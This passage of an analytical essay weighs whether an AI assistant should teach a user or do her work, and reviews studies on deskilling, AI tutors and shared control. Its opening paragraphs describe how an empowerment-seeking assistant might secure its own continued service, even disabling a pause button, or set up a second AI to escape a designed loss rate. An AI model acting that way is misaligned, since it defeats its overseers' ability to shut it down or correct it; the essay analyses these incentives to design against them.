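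Staying in service can raise the assistant's score by more than teaching does. Suppose there is a real 1% chance per week that the charity will cancel its subscription, and γ is 0.9. For an untaught bookkeeper, removing this risk adds 3.3 bits, because she would have 4 bits in every week when she would otherwise have none. The lesson's net gain is only 0.48 bits. If the assistant could talk the charity into a permanent contract, it would do that instead of teaching, unless she lost more than 2.8 bits as a result. Heitzig and Potham suggest in their 2025 paper that an assistant that considers itself very empowering might even disable the pause button.

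The added loss rate reduces this problem. The assistant can't change the rate, so it creates no incentive for self-protection. It also makes real dangers matter less, because an assistant that expects to be gone soon gains less by avoiding them. With an added rate of 10% a week, removing the 1% danger is worth about 0.9 bits instead of 3.3, or only 0.2 if the bookkeeper has already had the lesson. This would be a good argument for the proposal even if dependence were not a concern.

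However, the assistant could prepare for its absence without teaching anyone. It could build templates that fill in automatically from the donor records. If these kept producing eight reports after the assistant had gone, the bookkeeper would have the same 3 bits as after the lesson. That would be a good outcome for many office tasks, although she would be stuck when a template broke. The assistant could also set up a second AI system that the added loss rate does not cover. The bookkeeper would then depend on that system as much as she had on the assistant. To prevent this, a designer would have to apply the loss rate to every AI system the bookkeeper might rely on.

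### False beliefs and real absences

An assistant that assumes a 10% weekly loss rate gives itself a 0.4% chance of lasting a year. If it could learn from experience, it would soon conclude that the rate was wrong. Placing the rate in a layer around the learned model prevents this correction, but the false assumption then affects all of the assistant's plans, not just its lessons. Suppose a new donor database would reduce the bookkeeper's power by 2 bits in its first week, then add 0.3 bits every week the assistant is there to run it. At γ = 0.9, if the assistant stays, the later gains total 2.7 bits after discounting, which is more than the initial loss. With the assumed loss rate they total only 1.3 bits, so the assistant would not set up the database.

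A designer can get the same teaching without the false belief. In the model with separate outages, the person's expected power in each later week is

(1−u) × assisted capability + u × unassisted competence

An assistant that assumes a 10% chance of an outage therefore makes the same choice between teaching and doing as one that assumes it will always be available but whose objective gives unassisted competence a 10% weight. The second design is better because it makes the designer's preference for independence explicit. The assistant can then use accurate forecasts for everything else, including when the bookkeeper asks how long the service will last.

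Another option is to schedule real absences. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if manual control is impractical. If the bookkeeper worked without the assistant for one half-day out of ten, u would actually be 10%, which is above the 7.4% threshold at γ = 0.9. Once she could make eight reports, the absences would reduce her power by about 0.1 bits a week. They would also keep her in practice and show what she can do alone.

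Planned absences differ from fake breakdowns. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Some workplaces already restrict AI use openly. Singh and colleagues list a minimum number of cases that a person must handle before getting access to AI, and a rule at Shell that early-career employees must frame a problem before using it. Some workers may welcome periods without AI. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

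### Who should set the rate

The provider knows most about outages and its plans to retire a model, but it may profit from customers who cannot manage without it. Its published figures also may not match the availability a particular customer gets. OpenAI says on its status page that it reports availability across all subscription levels and models, and that an individual customer's availability may differ.

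An employer has a different reason to set the rate too low. When workers can change jobs, a firm that pays for their practice may lose them to a competitor. In one example by Singh and colleagues, two identical firms end up with opposite policies. One builds its workers' skills and earns 7.47 per worker. The other gives its workers no practice, later hires from the same pool of workers, and earns 7.73.

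The person using the assistant is best placed to know how long she will have access to it. She can lose access even while the service is running perfectly. For example, a bookkeeper who plans to leave in the spring for a job at a charity that does not use AI will almost certainly lose access within months, and the provider and her current employer may both be unaware of this.

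## What do experiments show about skills after people work with AI?

Most of the figures so far have been invented, including what a person gives up during a lesson, what the lesson is worth once the AI is gone, and how fast the skill fades. Researchers can roughly estimate these figures by giving some people AI help, taking it away, and comparing those people with others who had none.

Psychologists studied cognitive offloading well before chatbots. Risko and Gilbert wrote about it in 2016, when the usual examples were notes, calculators and search engines. Liu, Christian and colleagues review this work in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. People do better while they have an aid but risk doing worse without it. Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) found that offloading boosted performance but diminished memory.

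A chatbot can take over reasoning as well as remembering, so people who rely on one could lose more of their skills. Microsoft's evidence review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reports that students who depended too much on chatbots formed memories less well, and that using general-purpose chatbots without safeguards harmed students' critical thinking.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

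Liu and colleagues ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other group had no AI. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem's solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got it at once. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and both groups faced three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

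| Trial | People analyzed | Solved alone: no-AI group / AI group | Skipped: no-AI group / AI group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 74% / 57% | 11% / 20% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 77% / 71% | 7% / 10% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% / 76% | 1% / 8% | 0.42 |

The effect size is the gap in problems solved, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

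The first trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test with the chatbot's answers. After all exclusions, the AI group lost 3% of its members and the other group lost 26%, so more of the weaker people remained in the AI group. The second trial used a short test before anyone got help, and each group lost about 12%. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

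A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so part of each gap comes from people who stopped trying. If people had solved the skipped problems as often as the ones they attempted, the gaps would have been about 12, 4 and 7 points instead of 17, 6 and 13. By this estimate, giving up explains less than half of each gap. The true share is probably smaller, because people probably skip the problems they find hardest.

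In the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the group without AI. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, these results don't establish that getting answers harmed their skills or that asking for hints didn't. The 37 people who reported not using it at all solved 89%, although they had worked under nearly the same conditions as the group without AI, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, although the groups had similar scores on the first test.

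### Learning something new

Most adults first met fractions at school. Two other randomized experiments tested people on material they were still learning.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied high school students in Turkey practicing mathematics. One group used ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and a third had no AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the hint-only version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did no better or worse on the test.

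The guarded version therefore avoided the harm but added no skill that the test could detect. Its users solved more than twice as many practice problems but apparently learned no more from them. An assistant that judged its teaching by how well people did with its help would have concluded that it had taught them very well.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic with 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers. They had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year, but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other did not. Both groups knew beforehand that there would be a quiz afterward, which they took without AI.

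The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

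The programmers' loss was proportionally larger than the Turkish students', although both experiments are often summarized as a 17% loss. The students scored 17% lower than the other group in their experiment, while the programmers scored 17 percentage points lower, which is a 25% loss.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

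| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
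| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so the 86%, which comes from two people, is only anecdotal. The last row is more interesting because those seven people scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. They also ran into many errors and resolved them without the assistant. Anthropic suggests that having more errors to fix also helped the group without AI do well on the error questions.

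Being able to diagnose errors could also help people work with an AI, as checking totals could help the bookkeeper. But the quiz measured only what people could do alone, not whether those who scored higher would later get better results from an AI.

### Experienced doctors

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied people who already had the skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four centers in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each center's first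 100 examinations after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

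The study was not randomized and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they could not check whether doctors were hurrying.

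The results with the AI switched on add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points, so we might have expected a rate of about 36%. Fading skill could have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so could a heavier workload or different patients.

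Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also finds it unclear whether patients were chosen at random for examinations without AI after the system arrived. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes that the overall detection rate was well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

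A larger observational study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection without AI after the system's introduction. It tracked detection over time in 4,712 patients in two groups matched on their characteristics, one examined with AI and an equally large one without. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good at it, and those who had been less good showed no significant change. In Poland, by contrast, the centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

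The evidence that experts who work with AI lose skill within three months is weak. One study showed a drop that has several other possible causes, and a larger study showed no drop. It is still plausible that doctors look less carefully when they expect a computer to point out growths. There is much better evidence, from randomized experiments, that beginners learn less.

### When AI help leaves people more skilled

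AI help can also improve how well people perform on their own. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

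This study and Liu and colleagues' used different comparison groups, so their results may not conflict, though they look opposite. In the fraction trials, people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they gave a wrong answer, so the trials compared the chatbot with practice and feedback. The other study compared ChatGPT's hints with no help at all. A bookkeeper who wouldn't otherwise know how to start a spreadsheet could learn a good deal from an assistant's worked example, even if she would learn more by trying the formula and seeing where it failed.

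*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) pooled results from many studies and found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer interventions. This is some evidence against the idea that harm builds up steadily with use, but a pooled analysis compares different groups of students rather than following the same students over time.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, examined what people say to an assistant. Participants played the last moves of a board game with an AI coach available, then played similar positions alone. One study used Connect Four, with 139 people, and another used Othello, with 111. The coach always had the best next move, and the researchers let it tell anyone who asked. This kept the quality of the advice nearly constant while the conversations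 varied.

People who thought aloud, telling the coach how they saw the position or what they planned, tended to play better alone afterward (correlation +0.36), while people who asked directly for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Explanations of the current position from the coach also correlated with better play later (+0.23), and being told the next move correlated with worse play (−0.24).

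These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that thinking aloud could account for about 13% of the variation in people's rankings, and asking directly for about 5%. They also do not establish causation, because someone who understands the game has more to say about a position and less need to ask for the move. Li and colleagues excluded people who considered themselves skilled and recorded each person's first move before the coach became available, but one move is a rough measure of ability. Nobody was assigned to think aloud, so an assistant that required it of everyone might not produce the same result.

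### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and giving up

These findings call for different responses, although "deskilling" is often used as a label for all of them. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from medical education. *Deskilling* is skill atrophy, *never-skilling* is failing to acquire an ability that should have developed, and *mis-skilling* is acquiring a flawed ability that looks like real learning. As an example of mis-skilling, the paper cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanations did. The students' confidence also no longer matched how often they were right.

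The Turkish students and the programmers are cases of never-skilling, since neither group had a skill to lose. Only the Polish study was designed to detect deskilling. The fraction trials are harder to classify, because fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to subtract fractions but long enough to miss some practice. People who had mainly asked for answers also skipped 13% of problems, compared with 7% in the group without AI.

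Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people give up. A chatbot that answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so their own work feels slower. People who rarely work alone may also never find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation. If the first is right, the effect might wear off once people get used to their own pace again.

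An assistant would need to respond differently in each case. A bookkeeper who never learned formulas needs a lesson, and one who is forgetting them needs practice. One who knows them but gives up after a minute may need only encouragement and a reason to keep trying. Mis-skilling is the case an assistant is most likely to misjudge, because a person who confidently uses a wrong formula seems to need no help.

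Goal-attainment power would fall in all of these cases, so it is a fair measure of the damage, but it doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. An assistant that saw only the lower score could teach someone material they already knew.

### Dependence in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how common dependence is in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. An AI model graded signs of "reliance and dependency" in each conversation that passed an initial filter, and Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates:

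| Grade | Signs in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | The person treats the AI as one resource among many and copes normally without it | About 99% |
| Mild | The person checks with the AI out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The person has trouble functioning without the AI and is distressed when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
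| Severe | The person cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |

In severe cases, people consulted the assistant on medical, legal, family and work matters, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. They worried about message limits and losing their conversations. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe signs came from people who seemed to lack other support or to have rejected it.

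The rates are less precise than they look. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but mild and moderate are only one level apart. The rates also count conversations instead of people. Someone who consults an assistant thirty times a day is counted far more often than someone who uses it once a week, so 1 in 2,500 conversations does not mean 1 in 2,500 users.

The larger problem for the choice between teaching and doing is that these grades measure distress and loss of everyday functioning, not skill. The initial filter removed purely technical conversations, such as help with code, so it would have excluded those of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A bookkeeper who calmly had the assistant build every spreadsheet, and had forgotten how to build one, would probably get a grade of "none" because she would have no reason to mention what she could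 no longer do. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone became more dependent over time.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire skills, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover millions of people, but they show how people use the abilities they have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

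*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used field data on how people train for elite performance. It found a difference in practice style between cohorts that is consistent with practicing with AI. The difference did not come from established users changing their habits. This fits the idea that AI affects learners more than people who already have the skill, but the study could not establish that AI caused the difference.

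Surveys are even weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues cite one from 2026 in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Leaders may notice real changes in their staff, but they are not testing what people can do without AI.

### What the results are worth in bits

Test scores can be converted into the units of the one-lesson model. Suppose a person has n equally difficult goals and reaches each with chance C. With ζ = 2, her goal-attainment power is log₂(n × C²). If her chance rises from C₁ to C₂, her power increases by

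2 × log₂(C₂/C₁)

which does not depend on the number of goals. Treating test scores as these chances gives an estimate of the reserve value of having worked alone:

| Comparison | Score after working alone / with AI | Difference in power without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, second trial | 77% / 71% | 0.23 bits |
| Reading comprehension | 89% / 76% | 0.46 bits |
| School mathematics, ordinary ChatGPT | 17% lower with AI | 0.54 bits |
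| School mathematics, guarded version | No difference | 0 bits |
| Programmers learning Trio | 67% / 50% | 0.84 bits |

These values are far below the 3 bits assumed for the bookkeeper, who went from one report to eight. This is expected, because a full lesson should teach more than a short practice session. The conversion is crude, since answering a quiz question is not a goal people have in life. But the table suggests that a single decision to let someone work alone is usually worth less than a bit.

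What people give up to learn varies even more. The programmers gave up about two minutes, or about five and a half compared with the four people who had the AI write everything. If an AI could build both features in one minute, they would give up most of the session. The Turkish students who practiced without AI solved fewer problems than those who used ordinary ChatGPT, whose 48% advantage is worth 1.13 bits by the same conversion.

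The school experiment therefore provides both numbers the break-even formula needs, a lesson cost of 1.13 bits and a reserve value of 0.54 bits. If the whole practice period counts as one week, letting students work alone gives them more power at γ = 0.9 when the chance of losing the AI is above 3% a week, and at γ = 0.99 when it is above 0.02%. Both thresholds are higher than in the bookkeeper's case (0.8% and 0.007%) because the students gave up more relative to what they gained.

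But these thresholds hold only if the students' advantage lasts forever. If it instead shrinks by 10% a week, with or without the AI, the threshold rises from 3% to about 16% at γ = 0.9, and from 0.02% to 3.6% at γ = 0.99.

No one knows how long the advantage lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say that the effect might not persist for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict longer-term skill. Liu and colleagues do cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting harm among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework, but none of these experiments followed people for years.

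How fast an existing skill decays is even less certain. Park and colleagues estimate that colonoscopy skill decays by 2% a week, but they treat the Polish result of 22.4% as a measurement taken after 12 weeks, when it is an average over the months after the AI arrived. A steady decline would have to be faster than 2% a week to produce that average. If workload or the mix of patients caused the drop, the true rate could be zero.

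These studies also didn't measure how quickly people recover once the AI is gone, which could matter more than how quickly they forget. In the one-lesson model, an untaught bookkeeper who loses the assistant has 0 bits in every later week. If she could teach herself the eight reports in her first week without it, the earlier lesson would save her only that one week. The break-even loss rate would then rise from 0.8% to 22% at γ = 0.9, and from 0.007% to 2% at γ = 0.99. An experiment that took the AI away and kept testing people for the next few months would help a designer decide whether an assistant should teach.

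## Can an assistant do the task and teach at the same time?

The bookkeeper's assistant could also teach her while doing most of the work. Suppose it builds fifteen kinds of report on request and lets her try the sixteenth herself, with hints. Her power that week is at least log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits, so she gives up at most about 0.09 bits to learn, instead of 2. If she learns one new kind of report each week, she needs seven weeks to go from one kind to eight, and gives up at most about 0.65 bits in total.

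A lower lesson cost makes teaching worthwhile over shorter horizons and with a more dependable assistant. With the reserve value still at 3 bits, the break-even rule from the one-lesson model gives these results:

| Lesson cost | Break-even loss rate at γ = 0.5 | Break-even loss rate at γ = 0.9 | Horizon needed at a 1% loss rate, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 50% | 0.8% | 13 weeks |
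| 0.5 bits | 9% | 0.19% | 7 weeks |
| 0.1 bits | 1.7% | 0.04% | 4 weeks |

If the lesson took nothing away from her, teaching would be the better choice at any loss rate above zero. Researchers have tried to get close to this, mostly with vehicles that a person and a computer steer together.

### Correcting only the expensive mistakes

Bragg and Brunskill (2019) argued in *Fake It till You Make It* that an assistant can often support people's performance while still letting them learn or stay in practice. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, compares the Q-value of each action the learner chooses with that of the best available action. An action's Q-value is the total reward to expect from taking it and acting well from then on. If the difference between the two Q-values is below a threshold, the learner's action stands. Above the threshold, the algorithm may substitute the expert's action,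 with a probability proportional to the difference.

Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the probability of an override is 1% per point lost. If a pilot fires a thruster slightly late and loses 2 points, the assistant lets the pilot see the result. If a mistake would lose 80 points, the assistant corrects it four times in five. Similarly, it would let the bookkeeper put the columns in an awkward order but would usually stop her from paying an invoice twice. Most of the mistakes she learns from are then small, so she loses little while learning.

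Bragg and Brunskill report that this greatly improved learning in several domains, including a complex flight control task, while performance stayed high. But the algorithm needs good estimates of how much reward every action leads to, which are available for a simulated aircraft but rarely for office work. It also corrects people only when they make mistakes, so a bookkeeper who kept making the one report she already knew would learn nothing new.

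### Steering people to where they can learn

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant that looks for situations a person can learn from. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone.

Their method builds on ordinary shared control, which blends the person's steering with an expert program's. The assistance level α is the expert's weight in the blend, so at α = 0.8 the expert's steering counts for 80% and the person's for 20%.

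The algorithm first estimates how *learnable* each situation is. It uses recorded attempts, some with help and some without, to predict the reward a person will get from that situation onward:

Learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The result is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. These invented figures for a spacecraft that has to land on a pad show how it works:

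| Position of the craft | Reward with help | Reward without help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight above the pad | 220 | 210 | 10 |
| Off to one side | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Far away and falling fast | −150 | −160 | 10 |

The learner can learn the most when she starts to one side of the pad. She can already land from straight above it, and from far away even help rarely prevents a crash.

Next, the algorithm generates several possible paths from the craft's current position and scores each one:

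Score = w₁ × average learnability along the path + w₂ × task reward

The assistant scores each path by adding its learnability, weighted by w₁, to its task reward, weighted by w₂. It takes the first step of the highest-scoring path and then repeats the search. Srivastava and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. Suppose a direct path has a learnability of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9, while a detour has a learnability of 0.7 and a task reward of 0.6. The detour scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.55. If w₁ were 0.2 and w₂ were 0.8, the direct path would score higher, at 0.76 to 0.62.

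Finally, the algorithm reduces its help where learning is likely, by multiplying α by (1 − learnability). With α at 0.8 and learnability at 0.75, the expert's share drops to 0.2. It does this because people can learn from an outcome only if they can tell that their own actions caused it, and strong help hides this.

As the learner improves, the algorithm updates its estimates using her new attempts with and without help, so she has to work alone from time to time.

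Unlike Stochastic Q-Bumpers, this method doesn't need the value of every action, and it makes no assumption about how the learner updates her behavior. It still needs an expert program that can do the task.

Its main weakness is that learnability, as defined here, measures how much the expert's help improves the result, not how much a person learns. These can differ when the expert is very good. If the expert could land the craft from anywhere, help would improve the result most where the learner does worst alone. The algorithm would rate those situations as the most learnable and reduce its help there.

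### Spacecraft, racing cars and parking spaces

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on Lunar Lander, the game that Du and colleagues had used for their copilot. The simulated students were learning algorithms that practiced for 300 games. The researchers compared five ways of practicing, including Bragg and Brunskill's method, plain blending and no help.

Students who had practiced with Proximal State Nudging did best when they flew alone afterward, better even than students who had practiced without help, who learned slowly and crashed often. While they had help, they earned about as much reward as students using Bragg and Brunskill's method, so they lost almost no reward compared with other kinds of shared control. Giving them more help by raising α above 0.1 did not improve their assisted flying and made them worse at flying alone.

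The researchers then ran two studies in a driving simulator with 60 people, mostly university students. In one study people raced around a two-mile track, and in the other they parked between two cars. Everyone drove alone, practiced with one of three methods, and drove alone again.

| | Racing | Parallel parking |
|---|---|---|
| People per method | 10 | 10 |
| Practice | 2 laps | 4 attempts |
| Gain in unassisted skill, compared with blended control | Lap time improved about 5 times as much | Over 7 times the gain from an unfamiliar starting angle, no clear difference from a familiar one |
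| Gain in unassisted skill, compared with practicing alone | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but lap time improved less | Larger, but clear mainly from the unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions during practice, compared with practicing alone | About half as many | Significantly fewer |

The sevenfold gain is less impressive than it sounds. Blended control taught people very little, so a modest improvement could be seven times as large, and with ten people per method the ratio is imprecise. On the racetrack, people were told to finish each lap as fast as possible, and those who had practiced alone improved their lap times most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers fixated on speed and neglected smooth control. That may be true, but a designer who cared only about lap times and could tolerate simulated crashes would have let people practice alone.

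The parking study also didn't test the balance between learning and performance. The researchers set the task reward to a constant, so it couldn't affect which path scored highest. The assistant guided people to the starting position with the highest estimated learnability, directly in front of the parking space. Its success is evidence that a well-chosen starting point helps people learn.

In both driving studies, the estimates of learnability came from other novices and stayed the same throughout the session of about an hour, so the method did not adapt to each driver as it had to the simulated students. The last test also came soon after practice, so the results don't show how long the skill lasts. The paper's title refers to skill atrophy, but the participants were learning a new skill rather than maintaining one they already had.

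The studies lack the comparison that matters most for choosing between teaching and doing, which is with an expert program that drives alone. The researchers measured what people give up relative to other forms of shared control, in which the person always does some of the driving. An assistant that does whatever the bookkeeper asks is more like the expert program, which would have far fewer collisions than any learner. People therefore probably give up more by being taught, relative to having the whole task done for them, than these studies suggest.

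Srivastava and colleagues propose extending the method to programming, where an assistant could decide whether to supply a word fragment, a line or a whole function. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant writes whatever is predictable, whereas one based on learnability would write what the programmer has already mastered and leave her the lines she can write with a hint but not yet alone.

### Choosing what kind of help to give

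In office work, an assistant can vary how much of the answer it reveals. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program to make this choice. Participants read about fictitious patients and picked a suitable form of exercise for each. For every decision, the program could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help only on request.

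The researchers had 142 people make decisions with randomly chosen kinds of help. From the records, the program learned which kind worked best in which circumstances, such as how certain the AI was, what the person already knew, and the person's *need for cognition*, a personality trait meaning how inclined someone is to do demanding mental work. The researchers changed the reward to produce separate rules for choosing help. One maximized accuracy on the current decision, another maximized accuracy on later questions without help, and a third combined the two.

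They tested the rules in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people made more accurate decisions with the rule trained for accuracy than with any other kind of support, whatever their need for cognition. People learned more with the rule trained for learning than with the accuracy rule only if they had a low need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment. That difference could easily be due to chance, since it appeared in one subgroup and then disappeared in an experiment three times as large.

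Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes this research as experiments with more than 1,000 participants. That total counts the same 316 and 964 people, so it does not represent another experiment. The clear success the school reports is in accuracy.

People with the learning rule made less accurate decisions while they had help, and in the larger experiment they did not learn measurably more. Buçinca and colleagues offer two reasons. The program gets feedback on accuracy after every decision, but its signal about learning is weak because it comes only from a few questions afterward. And perhaps none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people anything. If so, neither a stronger reward for learning nor an empowerment objective with a very long horizon would have helped, because the program could choose only among those four.

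In the records, people with a low need for cognition also rarely asked for help when it was available only on request. An assistant that waits for questions may therefore miss many of the people it could teach.

### Do AI tutors teach?

The bookkeeper's assistant would teach in conversation, and in 2026 researchers reported several randomized trials of whether conversational AI can do this. Three of them took place in ordinary classes and had very different results:

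| Place | How students came to use the AI | How much they used it | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In lessons that teachers designed and led | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 over eight weeks |
| Tennessee | By choice, during required practice | The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| University of Maryland | By choice, on the course website | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 in final grades |

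Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half of the classrooms used a version of the Gemini chatbot designed to guide students. In each of these lessons, the teacher introduced the aims, pairs of students worked with the chatbot, and the class discussed what they had learned. The chatbot gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76%. An outside organization wrote the tests.

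The gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Stronger students gained more, and the estimated gain for a student who started one standard deviation below average was only about 0.06 standard deviations. This matters for the bookkeeper because in the one-lesson model the case for teaching was strongest for people with the least skill, who may be the hardest to teach this way.

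The other classrooms kept their normal lessons, without the chatbot or the new lesson format, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working in pairs on a well-structured lesson. Google itself stresses that the teachers' contribution was essential.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that students also asked the chatbot for solutions less often over time, with such requests falling from 25% of questions in the first week to 10% in the last. People may therefore learn to use a tutor well, at least with a teacher in the room.

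Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) studied a tutor that students could ignore. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would use the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. Like the guarded tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, Khanmigo gave hints and withheld answers. Over two years, students in these grades gained slightly more than those in the other grades, who had the usual remedial teaching and often other practice software.

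The gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change. The trial is therefore better evidence about whether students will write to a tutor than about whether it can teach those who do.

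The negative result comes from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors a chatbot that drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the chatbot. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations and less certain. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. About 74% of requests to the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

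The chatbot probably did not lower grades by doing students' thinking for them. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and around 40% of those had a single session. If these users accounted for the entire effect, their grades must have fallen by 2 to 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student into the bottom 3%. A few sessions with a chatbot could hardly do that. Instructors or students may have changed their behavior in other ways once the tool was available, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. Bartanen also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in its tutoring mode, which guides students instead of answering at once. The trial therefore provides little evidence about AI teaching.

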